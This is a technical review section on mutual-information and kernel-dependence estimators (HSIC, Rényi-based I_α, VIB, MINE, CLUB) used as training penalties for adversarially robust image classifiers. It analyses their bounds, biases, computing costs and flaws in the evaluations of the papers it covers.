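The crossed code scores zero only because the kernel does not distinguish between the members of a pair, although a network may. Suppose one pair is a cat image and its attacked copy, the other is a dog image and its attacked copy, and the attack makes the network swap the two classes. The code then groups the clean cat with the attacked dog and the clean dog with the attacked cat. This is a crossed code, so HSIC and I_α are both zero, even though both attacks succeeded and the code holds 1 bit of information about which of the four images was the input.

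MIMIR computes its penalty on attacked images and HBaR on clean ones, so neither compares an image with its attacked copy in the same batch. But if the kernel is too wide to distinguish inputs that differ slightly, the penalty still can't measure how strongly the code responds to those differences.

### Shrinking the code

A network can also lower the penalty by scaling down its codes, which keeps all the information. If the two groups in the pair-keeping code are 4σ apart, the kernel value between them is almost zero. Dividing every code by 28 leaves the groups about 0.14σ apart and raises that kernel value to 0.99.

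| Code | HSIC | I_α, α near 1 | I_α, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-keeping | 0.25 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair-keeping, shrunk | 0.0025 | 0.045 bits | 0.014 bits |

HSIC has fallen by a factor of 100 and I_α by a factor of 22 or more. But the shrunk code still identifies the pair, so the true information is still 1 bit, and the next layer can undo the shrinkage by multiplying its weights by 28. Shrinking the code can therefore lower the penalty without raising the task loss, so the penalty pushes gradient descent towards it. The shrinkage would destroy information only if the code contained noise of a fixed size.

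A falling HSIC curve is weak evidence that mutual information has fallen. Xu and colleagues plot HSIC during pre-training with and without their penalty, and interpret the lower curve as a decrease in mutual information. But HSIC could also fall because the codes moved closer together. Kernel estimators respond directly to the spacing of the codes, which Adilova, Petzka and colleagues found is not a reliable guide to information.

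One remedy is to set σ to the median distance between the codes in the batch, a common rule that Ma and colleagues mention. Shrinking the codes then shrinks σ by the same factor, so the kernel values don't change. In the example, four of the six distances are between codes in different pairs, so the median is the between-pair distance, and the kernel value at that distance is 0.61 at every scale. HSIC stays at 0.098 and I_α at 0.72 bits.

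Ma and colleagues themselves use a normalised HSIC:

nHSIC = tr(K̃ L̃), with K̃ = K̄ (K̄ + cN·I)⁻¹

Here c is a small constant, and L̃ comes from L̄ in the same way. The formula replaces each eigenvalue μ of the centred matrix with μ/(μ + cN), which is close to 1 when μ is much larger than cN. With c = 0.00001, the pair-keeping code scores 1.00 before shrinking and 0.998 after. The loophole remains, but halving the score takes a further 22-fold shrinkage.

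### Kernel width

The kernel width σ determines the range of distances over which the kernel's value changes appreciably. As Ma and colleagues point out, the Gaussian curve is flat at both ends, so its value barely changes among very small distances or among very large ones. They use a width proportional to √d, where d is the number of dimensions, because squared distances between random points grow with d. Results still depended somewhat on σ with the normalised formula, so they also trained networks with several widths, averaged their final representations and fitted one classifier to the average.

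HBaR sets σ = 5√d. The kernel value then depends only on the mean squared difference per coordinate, divided by 50. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, this leaves a very narrow range:

| Two inputs | Kernel value |
|---|---|
| All black and all white | 0.980 |
| Images with a root-mean-square difference of 0.3 | 0.998 |
| An image and its attacked copy, at most 8/255 apart | 0.99998 or more |

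If the pixel values are instead standardised to a variance of 1, two unrelated inputs score about 0.96, which is still close to 1.

Over such a short range, the centred Gaussian kernel is nearly proportional to the inner product of the two inputs, so it behaves almost like a linear kernel. If the code kernel is equally wide relative to the codes, plain HSIC mostly measures squared covariances between input coordinates and code coordinates, and non-linear dependence contributes very little. Normalisation restores some of that contribution, because small eigenvalues count almost as much as large ones if they are well above cN.

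A kernel that is too narrow fails in the opposite way. Every point is then similar only to itself, so K and L are both the identity matrix whatever the encoder does. For four points, I_α is 2 bits and HSIC is 0.19, even if the codes are random noise.

### Batch size

Small batches make unrelated variables look dependent. Suppose an encoder ignores its input and assigns the four points to two groups of two at random. Of the three equally likely groupings, one matches the pairs and two cross them. On average, HSIC is 0.083 and I_α is 0.33 bits, although the true dependence is zero.

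This bias shrinks as the batch grows. With two equal groups on each side, the average HSIC of a random assignment is 1/(4(N−1)), or 0.002 for a batch of 128. The corresponding I_α is about 0.006 bits. The bias grows when the kernels distinguish more groups, and is largest when they are so narrow that they separate every point. An unbiased version of HSIC exists, but MIMIR and HBaR both print the biased formula. The bias affects training because it varies with the spread of the codes, so shrinking the codes lowers the bias along with the rest of the penalty.

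The problem can be worse for normalised HSIC. If the images in a batch are all clearly distinct under the kernel, K̃ is close to the centring matrix H, and nHSIC reduces to the trace of L̃. That trace is roughly the number of independent directions in which the codes vary. It does not depend on which code belongs to which image, so the penalty then acts as a limit on the dimension of the code.

Ma and colleagues cite a convergence rate of 1/√N for HSIC, so quadrupling the batch size halves the typical random error. The rate does not depend on the dimension of the data. This is a major advantage for images, because a few hundred points are far too few to estimate a probability density in thousands of dimensions.

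I_α also has an upper limit that depends on the batch size N. It cannot exceed the smaller of the two entropies, and N eigenvalues that add up to 1 have an entropy of at most log₂ N. Xu and colleagues pre-train with batches of 512 on CIFAR-10 and 2,048 on ImageNet, which limits I_α to 9 and 11 bits. A deterministic encoder can hold more than this about its training images, 15.6 bits for CIFAR-10 and about 20 bits for ImageNet's 1.2 million images. At these batch sizes, I_α cannot distinguish 12 bits from 20. A batch of 512 would also be too small to measure the 9.97 bits that a thousand-class task requires.

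### Computing cost

Most of the computation in HSIC is calculating distances between points. Comparing every pair of N points in d dimensions takes on the order of N²d operations, and centring and summing the products takes only N² more. Wang and colleagues report on the order of N²d operations for each layer they penalise, with batches of 128 on CIFAR-10 and 256 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They say the calculation parallelises well, so it adds little to the training time.

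Some implementations are slower than necessary because they multiply out the matrices inside the trace, which takes on the order of N³ operations. The entry-by-entry sum gives the same answer in on the order of N². Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their public code uses an N³ method. Their normalised formula also contains a matrix inverse, which ordinarily takes on the order of N³ operations.

Unless α = 2, computing I_α requires the eigenvalues of three matrices, one each for K, L and K∘L. Each decomposition takes on the order of N³ operations, which is about 134 million for a batch of 512 and 8.6 billion for a batch of 2,048, ignoring constant factors. The decompositions may not be the largest part of the computation, since the distances between 512 CIFAR-10 images already take about 800 million multiplications. But eigenvalue routines are harder to run in parallel on a GPU than distance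 calculations.

Xu and colleagues measured total pre-training time on four GPUs for MIMIR and for the masked autoencoder (MAE) it builds on, which has no mutual information penalty.

| Network and dataset | MAE | MIMIR | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 3.58 hours | 4.09 hours | 14% |
| ViT-S, ImageNet | 59.91 hours | 61.22 hours | 2% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 11.78 hours | 13.11 hours | 11% |
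| ConViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 7.33 hours | 10.0 hours | 36% |
| ConViT-S, ImageNet | 135.49 hours | 135.8 hours | 0.2% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to the penalty. But MIMIR also generates an attack for every batch, which the original MAE does not, so the penalty itself may add even less. MIMIR uses HSIC by default, so the table doesn't show how much the eigenvalue calculation in I_α would add.

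### Why penalty weights do not transfer

The weight λ multiplies a number whose size depends on the formula. The next table assumes that inputs and codes fall into the same groups of equal size, that the kernel value is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, and that the constant c is negligible.

| Estimator | Two groups | Ten groups | Upper limit, N = 128 | Upper limit, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
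| HSIC, divided by N² | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Normalised HSIC | 1 | 9 | 127 | 511 |
| I_α | 1 bit | 3.32 bits | 7 bits | 9 bits |

Increasing the number of groups from two to ten raises the true information from 1 bit to 3.32 bits. I_α follows this increase exactly here, while normalised HSIC rises ninefold and plain HSIC falls by almost two thirds. As Ma and colleagues note, HSIC has no interpretation in bits or nats.

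The upper limit of 0.25 for plain HSIC holds for any two kernels with values between 0 and 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every entry of K leaves entries with absolute value at most 0.5, and centring cannot increase the sum of their squares. The same is true of L, so the average of the products is at most 0.5 × 0.5. Dividing by (N−1)² instead of N², as Wang and colleagues do in their printed formula, raises the result for the four-point example to 0.44. For a batch of 128, it raises the limit only to 0.254.

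But Wang and colleagues report values far above that limit. For networks trained with the reward for label dependence but no penalty on input dependence, they give an HSIC between input and final layer of 43.71 on CIFAR-10 and 56.38 on MNIST. With their kernel width and pixel values between 0 and 1, the printed formula could give at most about 0.005.

The normalised formula would explain these numbers. Its limit is N−1, which is 127 for their CIFAR-10 batches and 255 for MNIST. The label values are stronger evidence. With ten classes, the centred label matrix has only nine non-zero eigenvalues, so normalised HSIC between code and label can be at most 9. The highest reported values are 9.00 on MNIST and 8.93 on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues also say that they built their code on the framework of Ma and colleagues, who use the normalised version. The README of the public repository, *HBaR*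 by Northeastern University's SPIRAL research group, lists the scripts for reproducing the results but does not state which formula they use. The explanation is an inference from the reported values, though the match at 9 would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

The difference matters to anyone who reuses HBaR's penalty weights. Without adversarial training, HBaR's weight on input dependence for CIFAR-10 is 0.006. With that weight, the penalty per layer is at most 0.0015 under the printed formula, but can reach 0.76 under the normalised formula with a batch of 128, about 500 times as much. HBaR also sums the penalty over all layers, so the same weight has a stronger effect in a deeper network.

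It is similarly unclear which HSIC estimator MIMIR used. Xu and colleagues print HSIC with division by N² and use λ = 0.00001, so the penalty could add at most 0.0000025 to the loss. Even λ = 0.001 would add at most 0.00025, yet clean accuracy in their test was almost seven points lower at that weight. They cite Ma and colleagues for their HSIC estimator. If they used the normalised version with a batch of 512, the penalty could reach 0.005 at the smaller weight and 0.5 at the larger, which would make the drop in accuracy easier to understand.

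The same caution applies when Xu and colleagues compare HSIC with I_α at equal values of λ. With a batch of 512, I_α can reach 9 bits, while HSIC can reach 0.25 or 511 depending on the formula. Equal values of λ therefore don't penalise the network equally, and a difference in accuracy may only reflect a difference in penalty strength. A fairer comparison would tune λ separately for each estimator or match the size of the two penalties' gradients.

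## Variational and neural bounds, including the Rényi bound

HSIC and I_α can both fall while the code still identifies every input, so a low value of either does not guarantee low mutual information. Adding noise from a known distribution to the encoder's codes makes such a guarantee possible. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard method, VIB. Amounts in this section are in nats unless marked as bits, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

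### The VIB bound

A VIB encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution p(z|x) and draws the code z from it. Mutual information is then an average of Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences:

I(X;Z) = E_x[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) ]

Here p(z) is the distribution of codes over all images. It mixes the distributions of every possible image, so nobody can compute it for a real dataset. VIB puts a fixed reference distribution r(z) in its place, which splits the formula in two:

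I(X;Z) = E_x[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ] − KL( p(z) ‖ r(z) )

A KL divergence is never negative, so the first term alone is an upper bound on the mutual information. The second term is the gap between the bound and the true value, and it is zero only if r matches the true distribution of codes. The bound holds for any distribution of inputs, including attacked ones, if the average is taken over those inputs, so a penalty computed on clean images limits only the information about clean images.

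Alemi and colleagues use Gaussian distributions. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code, and r is a standard normal distribution. Each coordinate then costs

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

and the penalty is the sum over coordinates. A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 cost ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82 nats.

How much of that is true information depends on the codes of the other images. If every image gets this distribution, the code carries no information and the gap is the full 0.82 nats. If half the images get a mean of 1 and the other half −1, the true information is 0.63 nats and the gap is 0.19.

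Because of the noise, the network can't lower this penalty by shrinking the codes without losing information, as it can with kernel penalties. If the network divides both the means and the noise in the two-group example by 28, the information is still 0.63 nats, but the penalty rises from 0.82 to 3.53 because the penalty is high for very narrow distributions. If the network shrinks only the means, the penalty falls, but the groups overlap more and information is lost.

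Gradient descent also needs a way through the random draw. The reparameterisation trick draws ε from a standard normal distribution and computes

z = μ(x) + σ(x) · ε

The randomness now comes from outside the network, so z is a differentiable function of μ and σ. One draw per image gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The full loss is the classifier's cross-entropy on z plus β times the KL penalty.

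On ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues trained a VIB classifier on features from a fixed, pre-trained network. With β = 0.01, it reached 80.12% accuracy with a bound of about 45 bits, compared with 78.87% and over 10,000 bits at β = 0. The code had 1,024 coordinates, so 45 bits is an average of 0.04 bits each, and most coordinates must have been almost pure noise. The total is still well above the 9.97 bits needed to distinguish a thousand classes. On MNIST, error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where the code held too little information to distinguish ten digits.

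Setting σ to zero at test time did not noticeably change how well the VIB networks of Alemi and colleagues resisted attacks. The bound is infinite without noise, so a limit on the number of bits passing through the code can't have protected those networks at test time.

### Replacing KL with Rényi divergence

The Rényi divergence of order α is a family of measures that includes KL as the limit when α approaches 1:

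D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α−1) · ln ∫ p(z)^α q(z)^(1−α) dz

Unlike the kernel-based I_α, it needs probability densities. Gronowski, Paul and colleagues (2022), in *Rényi Fair Information Bottleneck for Image Classification*, use the divergence in place of KL in the VIB penalty. D_α never decreases as α grows, so for α above 1 it is at least as large as KL, and

I(X;Z) ≤ E_x[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ] ≤ E_x[ D_α( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ]

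The new bound is therefore valid but looser. For a Gaussian coordinate and a standard normal reference, it is

D_α = αμ²/(2s) − ln σ − ln(s)/(2(α−1)), with s = α + (1−α)σ²

The coordinate that cost 0.82 nats under KL costs 0.98 nats at α = 2.

Below α = 1 the second inequality reverses, so the Rényi average is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the mutual information. In the two-group example, α = 0.5 gives 0.62 nats, slightly less than the true 0.63. A better reference does not fix this. If r matches the true distribution of codes, the KL average equals the mutual information exactly, so any smaller divergence understates it.

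Increasing α or the penalty weight raises the penalty, but increasing α also changes how heavily different codes are penalised relative to one another, whereas increasing the weight multiplies every code's penalty by the same factor.

| Mean and standard deviation of the coordinate | KL (nats) | Rényi, α = 2 (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.1 | 2.31 | 2.46 | 1.07 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.20 |
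| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 1.4 | 0.14 | 1.27 | 8.9 |
| 0 and 1.5 | 0.22 | Infinite | – |

When the noise has the same variance as the reference, setting α = 2 has exactly the same effect as doubling the weight. But α = 2 hardly changes the penalty on a nearly noiseless coordinate, and it makes the penalty infinite for one with a noise variance of 2 or more. This is odd for a defence against attacks, because nearly noiseless coordinates pass on small input changes most faithfully. Doubling the weight would penalise those coordinates more.

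Gronowski and colleagues instead aimed to make a classifier of eye disease work equally well for patients with light and dark skin. They mostly tuned α between 0 and 1, where the bound doesn't hold, and two of their three reported settings use α = 0.8. The best of these reached 79.42% accuracy, against 77.83% for the better of two KL-based methods. But their loss rewards two kinds of label information, and each KL-based method includes only one of them. Without a run with both rewards and α = 1, we can't tell how much of the gain is due to the Rényi divergence.

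They did not test this bound against adversarial attacks, and no one else seems to have published such a test. Any claim that it improves robustness is therefore untested.

### A tighter bound, but on the label term

Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, keep VIB's KL penalty unchanged and alter the part of the loss that concerns the label. The label information satisfies

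I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

where H(Y) is the entropy of the labels. VIB drops H(Y) because it is constant and has no effect on training. Weingarten and colleagues instead subtract an entropy term from the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + β · KL − min{ H(Y), H(predictions) }

H(predictions) is the average entropy of the classifier's output probabilities. Since the subtracted term is positive, the loss is closer to the true bottleneck objective than VIB's loss. But this comparison uses a version of VIB's loss that omits the constant H(Y). With H(Y) included, VIB's bound is at least as tight, because the minimum above cannot exceed H(Y).

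The practical change is a reward for uncertain predictions. If one ignores the KL term and assumes that the image determines the label, cross-entropy alone is lowest when the classifier gives the right class a probability of 100%. With the entropy reward, the best probability is about 78% for two classes and 18% for a thousand, with the rest spread evenly over the wrong classes. Such a classifier can still be right every time, because the right class still has the highest probability. The entropy reward does not limit the information about the input any more tightly than VIB does.

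For the image tests, Weingarten and colleagues put a new noisy classifier on top of a fixed ImageNet network. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. A better defence lowers the success rate of FGSM and increases the size of the change that Carlini-Wagner requires.

| Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM success, ε = 0.1 | FGSM success, ε = 0.5 | Carlini-Wagner distance |
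|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 77.2% | 68.9% | 67.7% | 788 |
| VIB, β = 0.001 | 73.7% | 59.5% | 63.9% | 3,917 |
| New loss, β = 0.001 | 75.5% | 62.8% | 66.4% | 2,666 |
| VIB, β = 0.01 | 72.8% | 53.5% | 62.0% | 3,318 |
| New loss, β = 0.01 | 75.0% | 57.6% | 64.3% | 1,564 |
| VIB, β = 0.1 | 72.1% | 58.4% | 62.0% | 3,318 |
| New loss, β = 0.1 | 74.8% | 57.9% | 64.8% | 3,575 |

The new loss recovers about two points of clean accuracy at every β. It is less robust than VIB in five of the six FGSM comparisons and two of the three Carlini-Wagner comparisons, so on images it mostly trades some of VIB's robustness for accuracy.

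The FGSM test was also weak. Raising the budget fivefold lowered the attack's success against the original, undefended network, even though an attacker with a larger budget can always use a smaller change. Nearly a third of the attacks on this network failed, whereas the undefended ImageNet model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 4/255.

The results on text look better. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacks either misspelled words (DeepWordBug) or replaced them with synonyms (PWWS). At β = 0.001, the network trained with the new loss had 93.2% accuracy on clean reviews, and the attacks succeeded 27.5% (DeepWordBug) and 28.4% (PWWS) of the time. With VIB, accuracy was 91.0% and the attacks succeeded 35.1% and 41.6% of the time. The original network had 93.0% accuracy, and the attacks on it succeeded 54.3% and 100% of the time. The attacks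 covered only 200 reviews.

Increasing compression with a stronger penalty, β = 0.1, removed nearly all the protection. Attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time with both losses, even though clean accuracy was still about 89%.

The successor paper, *The Supervised Information Bottleneck* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2025), no longer relies on the claim of a tighter bound. It derives the entropy reward from a second bottleneck, between the code and the classifier's prediction, and gives the reward its own weight. The method still does worse than VIB against the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, and the paper leaves tests with PGD and AutoAttack for future work. It also includes in its comparisons a bottleneck that conditions on the label. *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional* (Geiger and Fischer, 2020) proved that neither that bottleneck's bound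 nor VIB's is always tighter.

### MINE: learning a lower bound

VIB needs a formula for p(z|x). A learned estimator needs only samples, which makes it usable with encoders whose codes have no simple distribution. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, proposed the best known one, MINE. It trains a second network T, often called a critic, to give high scores to true pairs of an input and its code and low scores to mismatched pairs. Shuffling the codes within a batch produces the mismatched pairs. For any critic,

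I(X;Z) ≥ E_true[ T(x,z) ] − ln E_shuffled[ e^T(x,z) ]

and the two sides are equal for the best possible critic.

Suppose the images form two equal groups and the code is one of two symbols, identifying the group. The true mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A critic that gives +2 to matching pairs and −2 to mismatched ones yields an estimate of 0.67. If the critic gives 0 to every pair, the estimate is 0, which is still a valid lower bound but useless.

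A lower bound suits a method that tries to raise information, because the true value is always at least as high as the bound. Minimising a lower bound doesn't ensure that the true value falls. An estimate of 0.1 nats is compatible with a true value of 0.1 or 1,000, and the encoder can lower the estimate by storing information in a form that the critic fails to detect. In *CLUB*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) therefore call lower bounds inconsistent with minimisation. Belghazi and colleagues do use MINE for minimisation, however, and report that it outperformed VIB as a bottleneck. This approach can work if the critic stays close to the best possible one while the encoder changes, because the estimate is then close to the true value.

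*Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024) notes that the accuracy of MINE depends on the critic's capacity and on how well its training converges. A larger critic can come closer to the true value but needs more data, as *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) describes. That paper also shows that MINE is reliably a lower bound only with large samples, so on a small batch the estimate can be too high as well as too low. Belghazi and colleagues prove a formula for how many samples are enough to guarantee a given error. For a critic with 100,000 weights and scores between −1 and 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 nats takes more than 40 million samples by this formula, 800 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. MINE may work with far fewer samples, but without that guarantee.

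### MINE as a defence

Qian, Chen and Huang (2021), in *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference*, used MINE as a penalty on the codes of perturbed images. They trained some networks on images with random noise and others on adversarial inputs. They compared the MINE penalty with VIB's KL penalty using the same architecture and a weight of 0.001 for both, but the networks without a penalty had a different architecture. The attack was 40-step PGD.

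| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD at 0.03 | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.88% | 46.42% | 99.20% | 87.36% |
| KL penalty | 90.57% | 48.99% | 99.10% | 43.28% |
| MINE penalty | 91.47% | 62.47% | 99.17% | 61.25% |
| Adversarial training | 90.24% | 67.08% | 99.17% | 97.51% |
| Adversarial training with MINE penalty | 74.55% | 56.32% | 99.04% | 97.19% |

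MINE did better than KL on both datasets. But on MNIST the network was less robust with either penalty than with no defence, and at a budget of 0.2 its accuracy fell to 0.03% with both. Adversarial training did worse with the penalty than without it, though the difference in architecture may partly explain this.

The CIFAR-10 figures should also be treated with caution. An undefended network kept 46.42% accuracy under attack with a budget of 0.03. That budget is just under 8/255, at which the undefended model on RobustBench has 0.0% robust accuracy. This suggests that the attack was not working properly. If so, the 62.47% for MINE could be too high as well.

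It is also unclear whether the penalty measured mutual information. Qian and colleagues' printed algorithm trains the encoder, critic and classifier to minimise the same loss. A critic trained that way would learn to minimise the mutual information estimate, whereas MINE trains the critic to maximise it. Their code may differ from the printed algorithm.

Researchers still use MINE in bottleneck objectives outside this field, for example in *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations.

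### CLUB: an upper bound from mismatched pairs

Cheng and colleagues designed CLUB for minimisation. It compares how probable a code is given its own image with how probable it is given a random image:

I_CLUB = E_true[ ln p(z|x) ] − E_shuffled[ ln p(z|x) ]

The CLUB bound is always at least I(X;Z), and the two are equal only when the code and image are independent. If the encoder's noise has a known density, as in VIB, CLUB needs no second network.

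CLUB and VIB are loose in different places. In both encoders below, each code has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Encoder | True information | VIB bound | CLUB bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image has mean 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Half have mean 1, half have mean −1 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 4.00 |

Unlike VIB, CLUB is correct for a useless code, but it can be much too high for an informative one. When the noise is the same for every image, CLUB equals the variance of the means divided by σ², so it grows quickly as the noise shrinks. At σ = 0.1, the two-group encoder has a CLUB value of 100 nats and a VIB value of 2.31, although two groups can carry at most 0.69. A CLUB penalty therefore strongly discourages the separation between the codes of different classes that a robust classifier needs.

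Another upper bound, the leave-one-out bound, replaces VIB's fixed reference with the average of the other images' code distributions in the batch. With a large enough batch, this average comes close to the true p(z), so the gap nearly disappears. But Cheng and colleagues found the bound numerically unstable, probably because the formula divides by the other images' average density at a given code, which is almost zero when there is little noise.

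When p(z|x) is unknown, CLUB trains a second network q(z|x) to approximate it. The resulting estimate may not be an upper bound, but Cheng and colleagues prove that it is one if q, combined with the distribution of images, is at least as close in KL divergence to the distribution of true pairs as to that of shuffled pairs. Otherwise the estimate can be too low, but its error is less than ε if the KL divergence from p(z|x) to q is at most ε.

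That second guarantee is useful only when ε is small. Suppose q ignores the image and outputs the overall distribution of codes. The two terms of CLUB then cancel, and the estimate is zero for every encoder. Here ε equals the true mutual information, so the theorem allows an error as large as the quantity being estimated.

When the encoder is noiseless and its inputs are continuous, the true mutual information is usually infinite. A smooth q still gives a finite value, which can serve as a penalty but can't be an upper bound.

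In *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024) choose each bound according to whether they want to lower or raise the information. They minimise a CLUB-based bound on the code's information about a private attribute, such as gender, and maximise a MINE estimate of the information that remains after an attack. The maximisation continues the worst-case approach of Zhu and colleagues, so it raises information about attacked inputs, whereas the penalty would lower it. The method trains four networks: the encoder, one for privacy, one for robustness and one to keep the code useful.

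### The inner loop

With a learned estimator, training alternates between the second network and the encoder:

1. Encode a batch, pair each image with its own code, and shuffle the codes to get mismatched pairs.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and update the second network. MINE's critic takes gradient steps to raise its estimate, while CLUB's q takes steps to make the true codes more probable.
3. Freeze the second network and update the encoder to lower the task loss plus λ times the estimate.
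4. Return to the first step, because the codes have changed and the second network is now out of date.

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Factor Disentanglement for Recommendation in Various Context Scenarios* (2025) applies this alternation with CLUB to recommender systems. CLUB's inner step is ordinary curve fitting, which is usually easier than training a critic while the encoder is trained to lower the critic's score.

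Both methods can give wrong estimates when the second network lags behind the encoder. Suppose the encoder in the two-symbol example swaps its symbols. The mutual information is still 0.69 nats, but the old critic now gives −2 to every true pair, and the MINE estimate drops from 0.67 to −3.3. Learned CLUB has the same weakness. If the two-group Gaussian encoder swaps its means after q has learned them exactly, the estimate goes from 4.00 to −4.00. Mutual information is never negative, so these estimates are wrong, yet the swap lowers the encoder's loss. Once the second network catches up, the encoder can lower its loss again by swapping back. More inner steps per round reduce this cycling but require more computation.

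MINE's gradient is also biased, even if the critic is given correct pairs, because MINE takes the logarithm of an average over a small batch. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by replacing the batch average in the gradient's denominator with a moving average over past batches.

### The estimators compared

In the table, N is the batch size, d is the number of input or code dimensions, whichever is larger, and K is the number of code dimensions. The computational requirements are orders of magnitude and exclude the encoder.

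| Estimator | Relation to the true information | Needs noise in the code | Extra network | Main cost per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | No bound | No | No | N²d |
| I_α | No bound | No | No | N²d, plus N³ unless α = 2 |
| VIB, including the version by Weingarten and colleagues | Upper bound | Yes, with known density | No | NK |
| Rényi divergence, α above 1 | Upper bound, never tighter than VIB | Yes, with known density and limited variance | No | NK |
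| Rényi divergence, α below 1 | No guarantee | Yes, with known density | No | NK |
| Leave-one-out | Upper bound, often unstable | Yes, with known density | No | N²K |
| CLUB, known density | Upper bound, loose when noise is small | Yes | No | N²K |
| CLUB, learned density | Upper bound only if q is accurate enough | Not to run, but for the guarantee | Yes | N²K, plus training q |
| MINE | Lower bound, given enough data | Not to run, but the true value may be infinite without it | Yes | Training the critic |

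## Penalising the layers of a classifier

HSIC needs neither noise in the code nor a second network, so researchers can add it to an ordinary classifier's loss without changing the classifier. HBaR, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, adds an HSIC term at every layer.

### HBaR's loss

For a network with M layers, HBaR minimises

loss = cross-entropy + λ_x · Σⱼ HSIC(X, Zⱼ) − λ_y · Σⱼ HSIC(Y, Zⱼ)

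X is a batch of images, Y is their labels, Zⱼ is the output of layer j, and both sums run over all M layers. The λ_x term penalises layers that depend on the image, and the λ_y term rewards layers that depend on the label. One training step works as follows:

1. Pass a batch of images through the network and keep the output of every layer.
2. Build a kernel matrix for the images, one for the labels and one for each layer.
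3. Compute two HSIC values per layer, multiply them by their weights and add them to the cross-entropy.
4. Backpropagate through the whole sum and update all the network's weights together.

The last step is the main difference from the original HSIC bottleneck of Ma and colleagues, which trains one layer at a time. When Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with that method, it reached 59.18% clean accuracy, compared with 95.27% for HBaR.

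HBaR can also be combined with adversarial training. The cross-entropy then uses attacked images, but both HSIC terms still use clean ones. The penalty therefore doesn't measure dependence on the attacked image x+δ and can limit that dependence only indirectly. Because the same weights process clean and attacked images, layers that respond less to differences among clean images may also respond less to a perturbation.

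A low HSIC on clean images does not guarantee that a layer is insensitive to small perturbations. Suppose one pixel is black in every clean image, as the corner pixels of MNIST digits are, and a layer multiplies its value by 1,000. The multiplier does not affect the HSIC computed on clean images, because the pixel never varies in them. But an attacker who brightens the pixel by 0.03 changes the layer's output by 30.

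### Two theorems and their limits

Wang and colleagues support the penalty with two theorems about a network with a single output, as in binary classification. They write the output as h(X) = g(Z), where Z is the code at any one layer. Theorem 1 limits how much the output varies from image to image:

Var(h(X)) ≤ M_X M_Z / (M_F M_G) · HSIC(X,Z)

M_X and M_Z are the largest absolute values that h and g can take. M_F and M_G are the largest absolute values of the functions in F and G, the two kernels' function spaces. These constants come from the proof in the appendix. The formula in the main text has M_F instead of M_Z, apparently a misprint.

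Theorem 2 limits the average change in the output when an attacker adds a perturbation δ of at most r per pixel. It assumes that the input values are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. In the appendix, the bound is

E|h(X+δ) − h(X)| ≤ r · d · [ R · M_Z · HSIC(X,Z) / (σ² M_F M_G) + 2M_X · exp(−R²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) ] + o(r)

Here d is the number of input values, R is a freely chosen cutoff, and o(r) is an error that becomes negligible compared with r as r shrinks. The proof relies on Stein's identity. For Gaussian inputs, the covariance between an input value and the output equals σ² times the output's average slope in that direction. If HSIC limits the covariance, it also limits the average slope, and when the slope is small, a small perturbation of the input changes the output little.

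Even if the proof were correct, the bound would be far from guaranteeing robust accuracy. It assumes that image pixels are independent Gaussians, which they are not, and Wang and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations. The o(r) term has no stated size at a fixed budget such as 8/255. The bound also applies only to an average over images. An average change of 0.2 could come from 20% of images changing by 1 each and the rest not changing, and a change of 1 may be enough to flip an image's label.

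The factor d makes the bound very loose for images. Suppose the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image have a standard deviation of 0.25, the output lies between −1 and 1, and M_F and M_G are 1. For a perturbation of 8/255 with R = 1, and ignoring o(r), the bound is 0.10 plus 1,542 times HSIC. The output cannot change by more than 2, so the bound is informative only if HSIC is below about 0.0012.

### Gaps in the proofs

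Both proofs depend on a lemma from *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (Greenfeld and Shalit, 2019). That paper used HSIC to make a model's prediction errors independent of its inputs, so that the model would still work when the distribution of inputs changed. The covariance between any function of X in F and any function of Z in G is at most √HSIC. The lemma gives the bound as HSIC, but the paper defines HSIC as the square of the norm that limits the covariance.

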